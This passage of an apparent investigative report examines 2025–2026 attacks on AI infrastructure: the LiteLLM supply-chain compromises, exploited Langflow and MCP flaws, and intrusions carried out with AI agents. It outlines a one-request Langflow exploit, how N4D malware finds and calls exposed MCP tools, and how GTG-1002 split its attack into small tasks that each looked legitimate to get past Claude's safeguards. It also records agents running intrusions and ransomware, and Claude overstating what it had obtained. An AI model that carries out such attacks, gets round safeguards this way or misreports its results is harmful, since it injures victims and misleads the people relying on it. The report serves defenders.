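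The malware was noticed partly because it malfunctioned, and it might have stayed online much longer otherwise. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that Callum McMahon of Futuresearch found it after the package crashed inside Cursor. Trend Micro describes production systems failing and runaway processes using all of a machine's computing power.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most reliable figure, 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, because PyPI runs the registry and quarantined the packages itself. LiteLLM's own advice that anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC may be affected is also consistent with a window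 longer than 40 minutes.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, escaped because the image specified fixed versions of its components.

### A bot or a human group

According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report attributes the LiteLLM compromise to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot. In this account, the bot exploited badly configured GitHub workflows in February, stole LiteLLM's token through Trivy in March, and published both malicious versions with no human direction after its launch. If that is accurate, this was one of the most serious attacks by an agent acting alone.

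Companies that investigated the malware attribute the attack to a human group instead. Datadog, Snyk and JFrog (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko) all name TeamPCP, which Trend Micro describes as a criminal group. These attributions are not fully independent, since some appeared on the day of the attack and security companies read each other's findings.

Two findings are stronger evidence than the number of companies. Endor Labs told ITPro that the servers and methods matched those in TeamPCP's month-long campaign against other software projects. Pluto found that the attack used the same public encryption key as the malicious code that TeamPCP planted on 23 March in KICS, a security scanner from Checkmarx. Attackers encrypt stolen data with such a key so that only they can read it, and anyone else who wanted the data would have little reason to use TeamPCP's key. TeamPCP also claimed responsibility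 for the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

The companies that were broken into don't settle the question. LiteLLM's account names no attacker. Aqua's updates, as Pluto quotes them, refer to a "threat actor" using stolen credentials, which could describe a person or a bot.

The two attributions may concern different stages of the attack. OWASP says the bot attacked GitHub workflows in February, and JFrog's researchers trace the Trivy breach to an abused GitHub workflow. The bot might have found a way into Trivy that TeamPCP later used, but that is conjecture, and people would still have been in charge of the LiteLLM release. TeamPCP might also have used AI tools while keeping control. The available evidence better supports the attribution to TeamPCP, and the claim that a bot did everything without human direction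 is unproven.

Help Net Security's article adds to the confusion by stating that anyone who updated LiteLLM received hackerbot-claw. Analyses of the two LiteLLM versions describe a program that steals credentials and opens a backdoor, not an autonomous bot.

### Downloads, files and victims

Help Net Security reported nearly 47,000 downloads of the LiteLLM package in three hours, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 in a shorter period, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM is normally installed around 1,700 times a minute, so roughly 46% of installations fetched whatever version was newest, which is within PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50%. At 780 downloads a minute, the package would have reached 47,000 in an hour, so Help Net Security's figure probably covers only part of the attack.

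Neither number is a count of victims. A build system may download the same package every time a programmer changes a line of code, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. Security companies and mirror sites also download packages without running them. The numbers can also be too low, because a company that installs a package once may copy the installation to many machines.

Data that surfaced in August is a better basis for counting. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files that the security company Hudson Rock obtained. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung and Cisco. The records held passwords, cloud keys and keys for AI services.

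The archive contains more than three files for every download PyPI counted. Repeated runs could explain that, since version 1.82.8 ran its malware every time Python started. The archive may also include material from TeamPCP's other attacks.

A name in a record can point to the wrong company. In one case, the person who had changed the code had a SiriusXM email address, but the server names showed that the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other records contain secrets but no company name, so the count of 2,488 organisations probably leaves out many victims even if every identification is right. GitGuardian (2026) points out that nobody can warn these unnamed victims.

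Hudson Rock examined the files directly, and another company, CloudSEK, reached a similar count of organisations using its own intelligence sources. This is good evidence that attackers took secrets from many real companies, which counts as confirmed harm. However, Hudson Rock has a commercial interest, because it sells threat intelligence and has added the archive to its product, and CyberInsider still calls the data "allegedly stolen". Finding a company's key in the archive also doesn't show that anybody has used it.

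CloudSEK estimated that 434,000 build pipelines "may have been exposed", a number almost identical to Hudson Rock's count of files. One pipeline can leave many files behind, so the true number of pipelines may be far lower. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) nevertheless described 434,000 pipelines as "impacted", without CloudSEK's "may".

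PyPI advises developers to set their software to wait a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM versions. It would not have been enough for postmark-mcp, whose malicious version came out on 17 September 2025, nine days before OSV published its record. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, as PyPI acknowledges, so a company that adopts the rule needs a way to make exceptions.

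### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build process and signed its Docker images so that customers could check where they came from. It also adopted PyPI's system of short-lived credentials, which left no permanent publishing token to steal. On 21 October 2026, attackers nevertheless gained control of LiteLLM's release system and used it to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. The valid signature showed only that the software came from that system.

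Two days after the attack on LiteLLM, Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced it to an administrative key that somebody had put in a public repository in May. LiteLLM deleted the file containing the key about three hours later but never revoked the key, according to GitGuardian's summary of their findings. The company had at first wrongly suspected that the attacker entered through a recently patched vulnerability, as Help Net Security reported in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

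On 10 October an attacker used this key to get into an internal LiteLLM service and obtained a GitHub token from an owner of the company's GitHub account. He then stole tokens from two more maintainers. He used the owner's token to override the protections on the release process and another token to approve the release, so a rule requiring two people's consent did not stop him. LiteLLM initially reported that the tokens had come from the service's logs, and that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that such logs record.

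The malicious version was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time the standard Docker images were also affected and remained available for about two and a half hours. GitGuardian knows of no source linking the October attack to the one in March.

The October malware was more clearly aimed at users of AI agents. It searched for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It stole from these agents but, unlike the Nx script, did not give them tasks. It also queried the database of LiteLLM's proxy server, where a company may keep its keys for every model provider it uses.

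## Break-ins through the servers that run agents

If an agent server is reachable from the internet and has an ordinary software flaw, an attacker can break in and steal the keys stored on it. This is more direct than poisoning a package, as attackers did with LiteLLM. The attacker doesn't have to deceive a model, and no model took part in most of the recorded break-ins.

The evidence that attackers exploit such flaws is firmer than the evidence that they use hidden instructions. Security companies have watched intruders break into decoy servers, and by 2 September 2026 CISA had put eight flaws in Langflow and LiteLLM in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The evidence is firmer partly because decoys and the catalogue both capture attacks on servers better than they capture hidden instructions.

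### How one request takes over a Langflow server

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents as diagrams. The user places boxes on a screen for components such as a language model, a database search and an email tool, then connects them to form a workflow. Each box contains Python code, which the server runs when somebody uses the workflow. The server usually also holds keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases.

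A user can make a workflow public so that visitors can try it without an account. The server therefore has to accept some requests from anyone, and CVE-2026-33017 is a flaw in how it handled them. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes the attack:

1. The attacker sends a single request to the part of the server that builds public workflows. He needs no password.
2. The request includes his own definition of a workflow, with Python code inside one of the boxes. The server accepts this definition, although a visitor only needs to run the workflow that the owner has published.
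3. The server runs the attacker's code without a sandbox.
4. The code reads the server's environment variables and configuration files, where the keys often are, and sends them to the attacker.

The server treats a stranger's input as instructions, as in prompt injection. But engineers can fix this flaw, because a server can refuse workflow definitions from visitors and still run the owner's. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) lists only Langflow versions before 1.9.0 as vulnerable.

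### Twenty hours from advisory to attack

Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, set up decoy Langflow servers within hours of the advisory. GCVE (2026), which copies CISA's entry, gives the catalogue date and the deadline.

| Time (UTC, 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | Langflow's advisory appears on GitHub |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attack on a Sysdig decoy |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying a decoy's environment variables |
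| 19 March | Sysdig publishes its findings |
| 25 March | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue |
| 8 April | Deadline for US federal agencies |

The attacks came from six internet addresses in 48 hours, but probably from fewer than six people and possibly from only two. Four addresses sent the same test within about 35 minutes, checking only whether the server would run a command. Sysdig thinks these four were likely a single operator. The other two searched for files that might contain passwords, and one of them also tried to install a second program that was already stored on another machine. Sysdig thinks these two were likely a single operator as well, because both sent their findings to the same server.

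Sysdig found no public exploit code on GitHub when the attacks began and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which described the vulnerable part of the server and how to get code into it. That is plausible because the whole attack is a single request. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) puts the first successful theft of data just before the 25-hour mark. The data came from decoys. The attacks would have worked on a real vulnerable server, but no organisation is known to have lost anything in them.

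In SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* (2026), one outside expert blames "AI-accelerated attackers" for the speed of the attacks, and another thinks the speed suggests coordination. Sysdig reports no evidence that the attackers used AI. The identical tests came from Nuclei, a widely used scanning tool for which anyone can write a template. One person with a few rented servers could therefore have produced the same pattern.

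The federal deadline fell 22 days after the advisory, close to the median of 20 days that Sysdig says organisations take to install a patch. An organisation working at that pace would have left its server vulnerable for nearly three weeks after the attacks began. Sysdig recommends software that detects an intruder's behaviour on the server, a type of product it sells. It also recommends taking Langflow off the public internet, which takes little effort and would have stopped these attacks.

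### Not every flaw goes that fast

Sysdig presents the Langflow case as part of a broader trend of attackers exploiting new flaws sooner. It cites the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks the time to exploitation and reports that the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024.

Some of that fall may come from how long researchers have been able to watch each flaw. The median covers only flaws that somebody has exploited, and by 2026 a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to be exploited, compared with two for a flaw from 2024. The medians for recent years therefore leave out flaws that take longer to be exploited, and will rise once those cases are counted.

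Several flaws in Langflow went weeks or years without a recorded attack. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) dates the first known exploitation of CVE-2024-37014 to August 2026, about two years after the year in its number. The first known exploitation of CVE-2025-34291 came 49 days after its publication on 5 December 2025, the date given in *Halting Problems* (2026). Sysdig saw an attack on CVE-2026-55255 on 25 June 2026, 64 days after Langflow merged a fix on 22 April. A company that patches within a month would have been safe from the first recorded attacks on these three flaws, but not from those on CVE-2026-33017. Companies have no reliable way to know in advance how soon a flaw will be attacked, although one that anyone can exploit with a single request may well be attacked quickly.

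Attackers also keep using flaws after they have been patched. In March 2025, Langflow patched CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that lets an outsider run code without logging in. RedGem's *New Flodrix Botnet Variant Exploits Langflow AI Server RCE Bug* (2025) reports that attackers later used it to spread Flodrix, a botnet that floods websites with traffic. In April 2026, someone used the same flaw to break into a decoy belonging to the security company VulnCheck.

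### Two intruders on VulnCheck's decoys

VulnCheck ran real copies of Langflow that it had left vulnerable and let intruders stay for weeks, which revealed much more than a record of attempts would. Reiter and colleagues describe two of the intruders.

One intruder was after credentials. VulnCheck put the decoy online on 12 May 2026, and he got in eight days later through CVE-2026-5027, which lets an attacker write files where he shouldn't be able to. Over about two weeks he installed a program that collects passwords and keys, software for routing traffic through the server, and a remote-access tool. On 30 May the collecting program ran for 20 seconds and sent off what it had found.

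The other intruder wanted computing power. He entered through CVE-2025-3248 on 22 April and was mining cryptocurrency by the end of May. On 10 June he turned off the server's audit log, which left a gap in the investigators' evidence. Two weeks later he used another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0769, to install another program, then began scanning for new targets and connected to another machine.

Reiter and colleagues conclude that both intruders were probably after money. The miner could have done the same on any badly protected server, and his attack did not depend on Langflow being an AI product. That a server runs agents matters more when credentials are stolen, because it may hold the keys to many of a company's other systems.

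VulnCheck counted more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three Langflow flaws on its decoys. TrendAI ran Langflow decoys from May 2025 to July 2026 and recorded 1,180 attempts against one part of the program (TrendAI, 2026). The gap may reflect different numbers of decoys or different ways of counting.

A third case, which Sysdig documented in June, did involve a model. CVE-2026-55255 lets a logged-in user run other users' workflows. *Langflow Becomes First AI Agent Platform Added to CISA’s Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (Callahan, 2026) reports that an attacker used this flaw twice to send another user's workflow a prompt asking for its API keys. The attacker put far more effort into taking over the server through another flaw that allowed them to run code.

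Callahan gives the workflow flaw a severity score of 9.9 and the code-running flaw 9.3. The attacker preferred the code-running flaw despite its lower score, because it needed no login and worked on any exposed server. The workflow flaw required an account, a workflow's identifier, and a server shared by several users. Reiter and colleagues list the workflow flaw at 8.4, which fits the attacker's preference better.

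### Langflow and LiteLLM in CISA's catalogue

Reiter and colleagues list the dates on which CISA added six Langflow flaws. CISA (2026) announced the first of the two LiteLLM entries in June, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers the second, from September. The table runs to 2 September 2026 and leaves out other products, so it is not a full list of exploited agent software. The deadlines come from reports on the individual entries, and a dash means those reports give no deadline.

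| CVE | Product | What an attacker could do | Added | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Langflow | Run code without logging in | 5 May 2025 | – |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Langflow | Run code through the public workflow feature | 25 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Langflow | Take over a logged-in user's account through a malicious website, then run code | 21 May 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
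| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | Inject commands that the server runs | 8 June 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Langflow | Run other users' workflows | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Langflow | Get the server to use code from an untrusted source | 21 July 2026 | – |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Langflow | Gain full administrator access and run code | 4 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | LiteLLM | Open an MCP session with a made-up token | 2 September 2026 | 16 September 2026 |

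CISA set two of the Langflow deadlines only three days ahead, following its new patching directive of June 2026. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, gives the August deadline, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1.10.1 as the version that fixes CVE-2026-9198. An organisation that had updated to 1.9.0 in March to close the public workflow flaw was still vulnerable to CVE-2026-9198.

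CISA also added flaws in two general-purpose products to its KEV catalog on 2 September. It set patch deadlines of 5 September for Kestra, which automates workflows, and 16 September for Starlette, a Python framework for web services. In June, Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) had found no confirmation that attackers were exploiting the Starlette flaw together with LiteLLM's. Help Net Security also had no details of the attacks on LiteLLM itself, and outsiders couldn't tell from LiteLLM's KEV entry who had attacked whom.

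VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is longer than CISA's. Reiter and colleagues count twelve exploited Langflow flaws, eleven of them new in 2026. Only six of the twelve were in CISA's catalogue. CISA added one of the six on the same day as VulnCheck, but it was 118 days behind VulnCheck on CVE-2025-34291 and 157 days behind on CVE-2026-0770.

VulnCheck sells its list, so it benefits from having more entries than CISA's free catalogue. But at least some of the extra entries are well supported. VulnCheck watched intruders use CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769 on its decoys, and neither is in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck's count was soon out of date. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks using CVE-2026-0768, which was not among the twelve.

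### A first that was the fourth

CISA added a Langflow flaw to its KEV catalogue in May 2025, and the one it added in July 2026 was the fourth. Callahan's July 2026 article gets this history wrong. Its headline calls Langflow the first AI agent platform in the catalogue, while its text describes the July entry as Langflow's second and dates the first to March.

Other articles contain similar errors. Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)* gives the federal deadline as 8 April 2025, almost a year before the flaw became public. Tech Jacks Solutions' *SCC-CVE-2026-0293* (2026) reports that Sysdig documented a full compromise within 20 hours of exploitation, but Sysdig measured the 20 hours from the advisory to the first exploitation attempt.

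Some counts of affected servers are also unreliable. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Censys, which scans the internet, found about 7,000 publicly exposed copies of Langflow. A month later Callahan wrote that approximately 7,000 servers were "currently under attack", probably using the same figure. Exposed servers are not necessarily vulnerable, let alone under attack. Reiter and colleagues found hundreds of Langflow servers that were active and still vulnerable, which is a better guide to how many an attacker could have broken into.

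These mistakes are easy to catch in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which is free to search and download. A search for "Langflow" brings up every Langflow entry with its date and deadline. The catalogue shows whether and when CISA listed a flaw, but not whether an entry was the first exploitation of an agent server anywhere.

### The link to an Iranian group

Researchers have connected one Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-34291, to MuddyWater, an espionage group that Securitricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) links to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The connection is real, but later summaries overstate it.

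To exploit this flaw, an attacker gets a logged-in Langflow user to open a web page he controls. The page takes a login token from the user's browser, which the attacker can use to enter Langflow as that user. He can then run code on the server, because Langflow lets users run Python. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports exploitation from 23 January 2026.

CrowdSec had trouble tracing the attackers because the requests came from the deceived users' own browsers. All the addresses it saw belonged to home internet connections, which fits this explanation but would also fit an attacker hiding behind rented home connections. CrowdSec concedes that it can't confirm the campaign's scale, and it published no count that others could check, but it judges the campaign to be professional and far-reaching.

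The link to MuddyWater comes from a server in the Netherlands that the attackers had left open. Ctrl-Alt-Intel, a research group, published its findings on 4 March in *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026). According to SOC Prime's summary, also titled *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), the server held custom programs for controlling hacked machines and other attack tools. In April, Oasis Security's *Multi-Stage Cyber Campaign Targeting Middle Eastern Critical Sectors* (2026) also described files from a server in the Netherlands. Its list of targets also overlaps with the one in Securitricks' summary of the earlier report. Both include Egypt, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Portugal, so the two reports may rest on the same evidence.

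Oasis Security is also more cautious about who was responsible, calling the methods "consistent with" MuddyWater. It bases this partly on the control programs' resemblance to ArenaC2, a tool previously tied to the group. But ArenaC2 was among the programs Ctrl-Alt-Intel recovered from the server it examined. If Oasis Security examined the same server, the programs may look alike partly because some of them are the same.

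Even if the attribution is right, it doesn't show that MuddyWater broke into a Langflow server. The attackers scanned more than 12,000 systems for at least five flaws, including one in Langflow and one in n8n, a workflow automation platform. Scanning can find servers with the Langflow flaw, but exploiting it also requires a logged-in user to open the attacker's page. The main entry method Oasis Security documents is guessing passwords for Outlook's web mail. The attackers stole passport, payroll and credit card records from an Egyptian aviation organisation, but Oasis Security doesn't connect that theft to Langflow.

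In June, Tech Jacks Solutions associated MuddyWater, without the qualifications, with a different set of Langflow attacks that Oasis Security's report doesn't mention.

### Tools without a lock

The flaw in LiteLLM that CISA listed in September concerns MCP. LiteLLM can connect a company's agents to MCP servers as well as to models. In versions before 1.84.0, an outsider could present a made-up token, receive an authenticated MCP session and potentially use the connected tools, according to eSecurity Planet. If those tools included a mailbox search, the outsider could have read a company's mail without sending the office assistant any hidden instructions. The CVE Program published its record, *LiteLLM* (2026), on 8 July, eight weeks before CISA listed the flaw.

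In August, Microsoft documented compromises of LiteLLM, Kestra and RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a language model. The intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency, much like the intruders on VulnCheck's decoys. The security company Wiz reported attacks over 90 days on decoys imitating LiteLLM and MCP servers. eSecurity Planet, which summarises both reports, names no victims.

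CVE-2025-6514 gets more attention than most flaws in MCP software. It affects mcp-remote, a connector that lets a program designed for local MCP servers use one on the internet. JFrog reported in 2025 that a malicious MCP server could run commands on the machine of anyone who connected to it through mcp-remote. The attack requires the user to connect to the malicious server, whereas attackers can connect to an exposed Langflow server themselves. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 and the connector has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times, but neither number is evidence that anyone has exploited it. JFrog published a demonstration of the flaw, which the developer has since fixed.

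An attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw in an MCP server that offers a tool for running commands and doesn't require a login, because anyone who finds the server can use the tool. *N4D Mesh Controller* (Mackie, 2026) describes N4D, malware that automates this attack. N4D connects to an MCP server, requests its list of tools, picks out those that run commands or read files, and calls them. Every MCP server answers the same requests, so the attacker doesn't need a separate method for each product.

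The researcher German Fernandez first documented the N4D malware in June 2026. Mackie, of the security company Datadog, later ran a newer sample in isolation with all its connections blocked. In two minutes, the sample tried to reach 742 addresses, looking for MCP servers, databases, container systems and other services. Mackie then gave it an imitation MCP server with a command tool that did nothing. The malware found the tool, called it with a harmless test command, and reported the result to an imitation of its controller.

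Mackie reports that the malware sample checked for several AI services, including Ollama, which runs language models locally, but didn't try to exploit them. An older version contains code for attacking other AI products, but that code never ran in the tests. The imitation controller also gave the malware no orders, so it may be able to do more than the tests showed.

The attackers' server was still delivering the malware when Datadog requested a copy, so N4D had not been abandoned. Mackie calls the campaign active but does not identify any organisation whose MCP server it took over. A company's own server could be open to N4D even if every program on it is fully patched, because an unprotected command tool there would not normally get a CVE.

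## Criminals and states using agents to break in

N4D can find and use an exposed tool without help, but it is an ordinary program whose author fixed its steps in advance. Since 2025 intruders have also used agents, which choose each command based on the last result. The two can look alike to a victim because both send commands faster than a person types.

How well investigators can tell them apart depends on whose records they have. The company that runs the model has the attacker's instructions and the model's replies, but it knows about the victim's network mostly from the model's output. A victim or honeypot operator has the commands that arrived and must work out what produced them. The attacker's own files may contain instructions, commands and results together, but investigators get these only if the attacker leaves them exposed.

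### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

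The group had built a program that connected Claude Code, through MCP, to common tools for penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to test its security). Once an operator entered a target, the program split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be security staff testing a client's defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

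People chose the targets and approved the step from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A model certainly took part, because the requests went through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic based its estimate of Claude's share on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. That is faster than a person can type, so the work was automated, but the attackers' program could have sent many of the requests in a preset order. The rate therefore doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

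It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10 to 20%, but measured by time, the operator's share in its two worked examples would be between 1% and 14%. Neither figure seems to include building the program. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part and the one that required the most human labour. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

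Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so a break-in that Claude reported to its operators may not have happened. The number of break-ins that Anthropic validated is therefore more reliable than the number Claude reported. CyberScoop doesn't distinguish between the two when it writes that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

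### What the critics wanted to see

Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that let defenders look for the same intruder on their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that investigators usually publish them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and described off-the-shelf methods that existing products already detect. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

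Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. If so, some defenders could act on the findings, but the public still can't check them.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools and how often people had to intervene. The overall figure of 80 to 90% doesn't show either. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be caught, and suspected that they wanted to be seen. Klein based the attribution partly on the group's working hours and on infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, but said he couldn't disclose all the evidence.

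The missing indicators are a good reason to be cautious about the details, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic invented or misread the campaign. In 2026 other companies described groups that divided the work in much the same way, with a person choosing the targets and a model choosing the commands. Those cases make Anthropic's account more credible, though they can't confirm its percentages.

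### A database copied in two minutes

Sysdig had evidence only from the victim's side of an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running Python in a browser, that gave outsiders a terminal. The attacker found two cloud credentials on the machine and used them to fetch a login key from the cloud account's store of secrets, then used that key to reach an inner server and copy an internal database. The last stage, on the inner server, took 113 seconds.

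Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, argues that a model was composing the commands during that stage. He has four main reasons:

- Later commands used values that earlier ones had turned up, such as a database password from a file.
- Many commands cut their output to a few dozen lines or divided it with markers, which suits a model that can take in only so much text.
- A comment in Chinese among the commands meant "see what else we can do".
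- The attacker copied a table named "credential" and five others that resemble Langflow's, although nothing on the server identified the application that used the database.

Clark concedes that a well-written script can pass values from one command to the next, and that any one of the output habits could be a careful programmer's. The comment is weaker evidence than he suggests, because scripts contain comments too, especially if a model wrote them beforehand. The choice of tables is also weak evidence, because the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying "credential" and didn't have to guess if the list came back.

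The speed isn't conclusive either. Eight sessions in 113 seconds is about one every 14 seconds, which a person could manage by pasting prepared commands, although spreading the sessions over six internet addresses would require software. Together, the signs make a model the most likely explanation, but they don't justify Clark's certainty. They fit a person working closely with a model nearly as well as an agent working alone.

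Sysdig says the whole attack took under an hour, but its timeline covers about 69 minutes, from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23. That includes a 48-minute gap between the end of the Marimo session and the first use of a stolen cloud key. Clark doesn't say whether the systems belonged to a customer or were decoys, so the case counts as an observed attempt.

### JADEPUFFER

Seven weeks later Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented ransomware attack run by a language model from start to finish. Unlike PromptLock, which was a university prototype, this was a real attack. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) uses that name for the attacker. The attacker entered a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, collected keys there, and moved on to a separate production server that ran a database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for a company's other software. The code Sysdig captured encrypted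 1,342 of these settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

The best evidence that the attacker used a model is how he dealt with errors. He created an administrator account but couldn't log in to it. Within 31 seconds of the failed login, he had sent 15 lines of new code that deleted the account, computed the password's stored form in a different way and created the account again, and the login then worked. When a server answered in an unexpected format, the next piece of code read that format. When a deletion failed because tables depended on each other, the next attempt first turned off the rule that had blocked it. A prewritten script could have handled these errors only if its author had foreseen each of them. Sysdig captured more than 600 distinct pieces of code, many with comments explaining why the attacker was taking each step.

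Clark also reports that the attacker read ordinary prose on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if the attacker had understood it. This happened again in sessions weeks apart. The text was apparently planted, though Sysdig published neither the text nor the reaction. A script would have ignored the text, but a person might have responded as a model would. A well-prepared script could have made the 31-second correction, but a person would have struggled to make it that quickly. Only a model easily explains both the response and the correction, so the evidence that a model was involved is stronger here than in the Marimo case. A person who copied error messages into a chatbot and pasted back its answers might also explain both, but would have had to keep doing this for hundreds of steps.

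The term "end-to-end" overstates how autonomous JADEPUFFER was. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports Clark's clarification that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim. Microsoft's annual security report of October 2026 still used JADEPUFFER as an example of the move to fully autonomous attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*.

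The extent of the damage is less certain than the model's involvement. Sysdig saw the production server only through the code that passed through the Langflow server. The Langflow server was probably a decoy, because Clark mentions planted text and a file saved inside a "jail", a closed environment for watching intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* also reports that by 20 July the attacker had returned to the same server with ransomware for destroying AI models. Some companies never close such a hole, but a real company would probably have done so by then. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted in July that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed the attack.

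The attacker's logs may still contain the encryption key, although Sysdig concluded that paying the ransom couldn't have helped, because the code displayed the key once and never saved or sent it. The agent corrected its mistakes by reading what its code displayed, so the key probably reached the attacker in the same way.

The origin of the Bitcoin address in the ransom note is also uncertain. The address is a standard example from developers' documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data, but it is also a working address with 737 transactions. Clark leaves open whether the model made it up or the operator supplied it.

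### What attackers left in the open

Between May and August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike found four attackers who had left their agents' files in folders that anyone could open over the internet, so investigators could read how the agents were set up and didn't have to infer which model was used from the style of the commands. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) describes the four. One used a supervising agent and an executing agent to break into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina and take patients' records. A Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage attack with a single command and stole customer data from an American software supplier. The least skilled attacker, who knew little about security, gave Claude Code 819 skills from public repositories and got into government and private networks.

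That last case is the best support so far for the claim that agents let unskilled people do skilled work, though CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that agents are making basic break-ins a commodity. Files like these are better evidence of how an attacker divided the work than of what he achieved. An agent may falsely note that it has obtained a password, as Claude did in GTG-1002, so investigators still need the stolen data or the victim's records to check such claims.

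CrowdStrike later recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda, an espionage group it links to China. On 17 October the group began using ARTEX, a free program that runs several agents together, and over 11 days it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. The transcripts show an operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file taken from its mail server in 2022. The file contained keys that nobody seemed to have changed since, and the agent used them to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes.

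Signs of AI in a tool prove much less. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) summarises a June case in which the security company Huntress examined an intruder's script. Placeholder text and needlessly elaborate fallbacks convinced Huntress that a model had largely written it. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a model was running during the break-in.

### The warnings of November and December 2026

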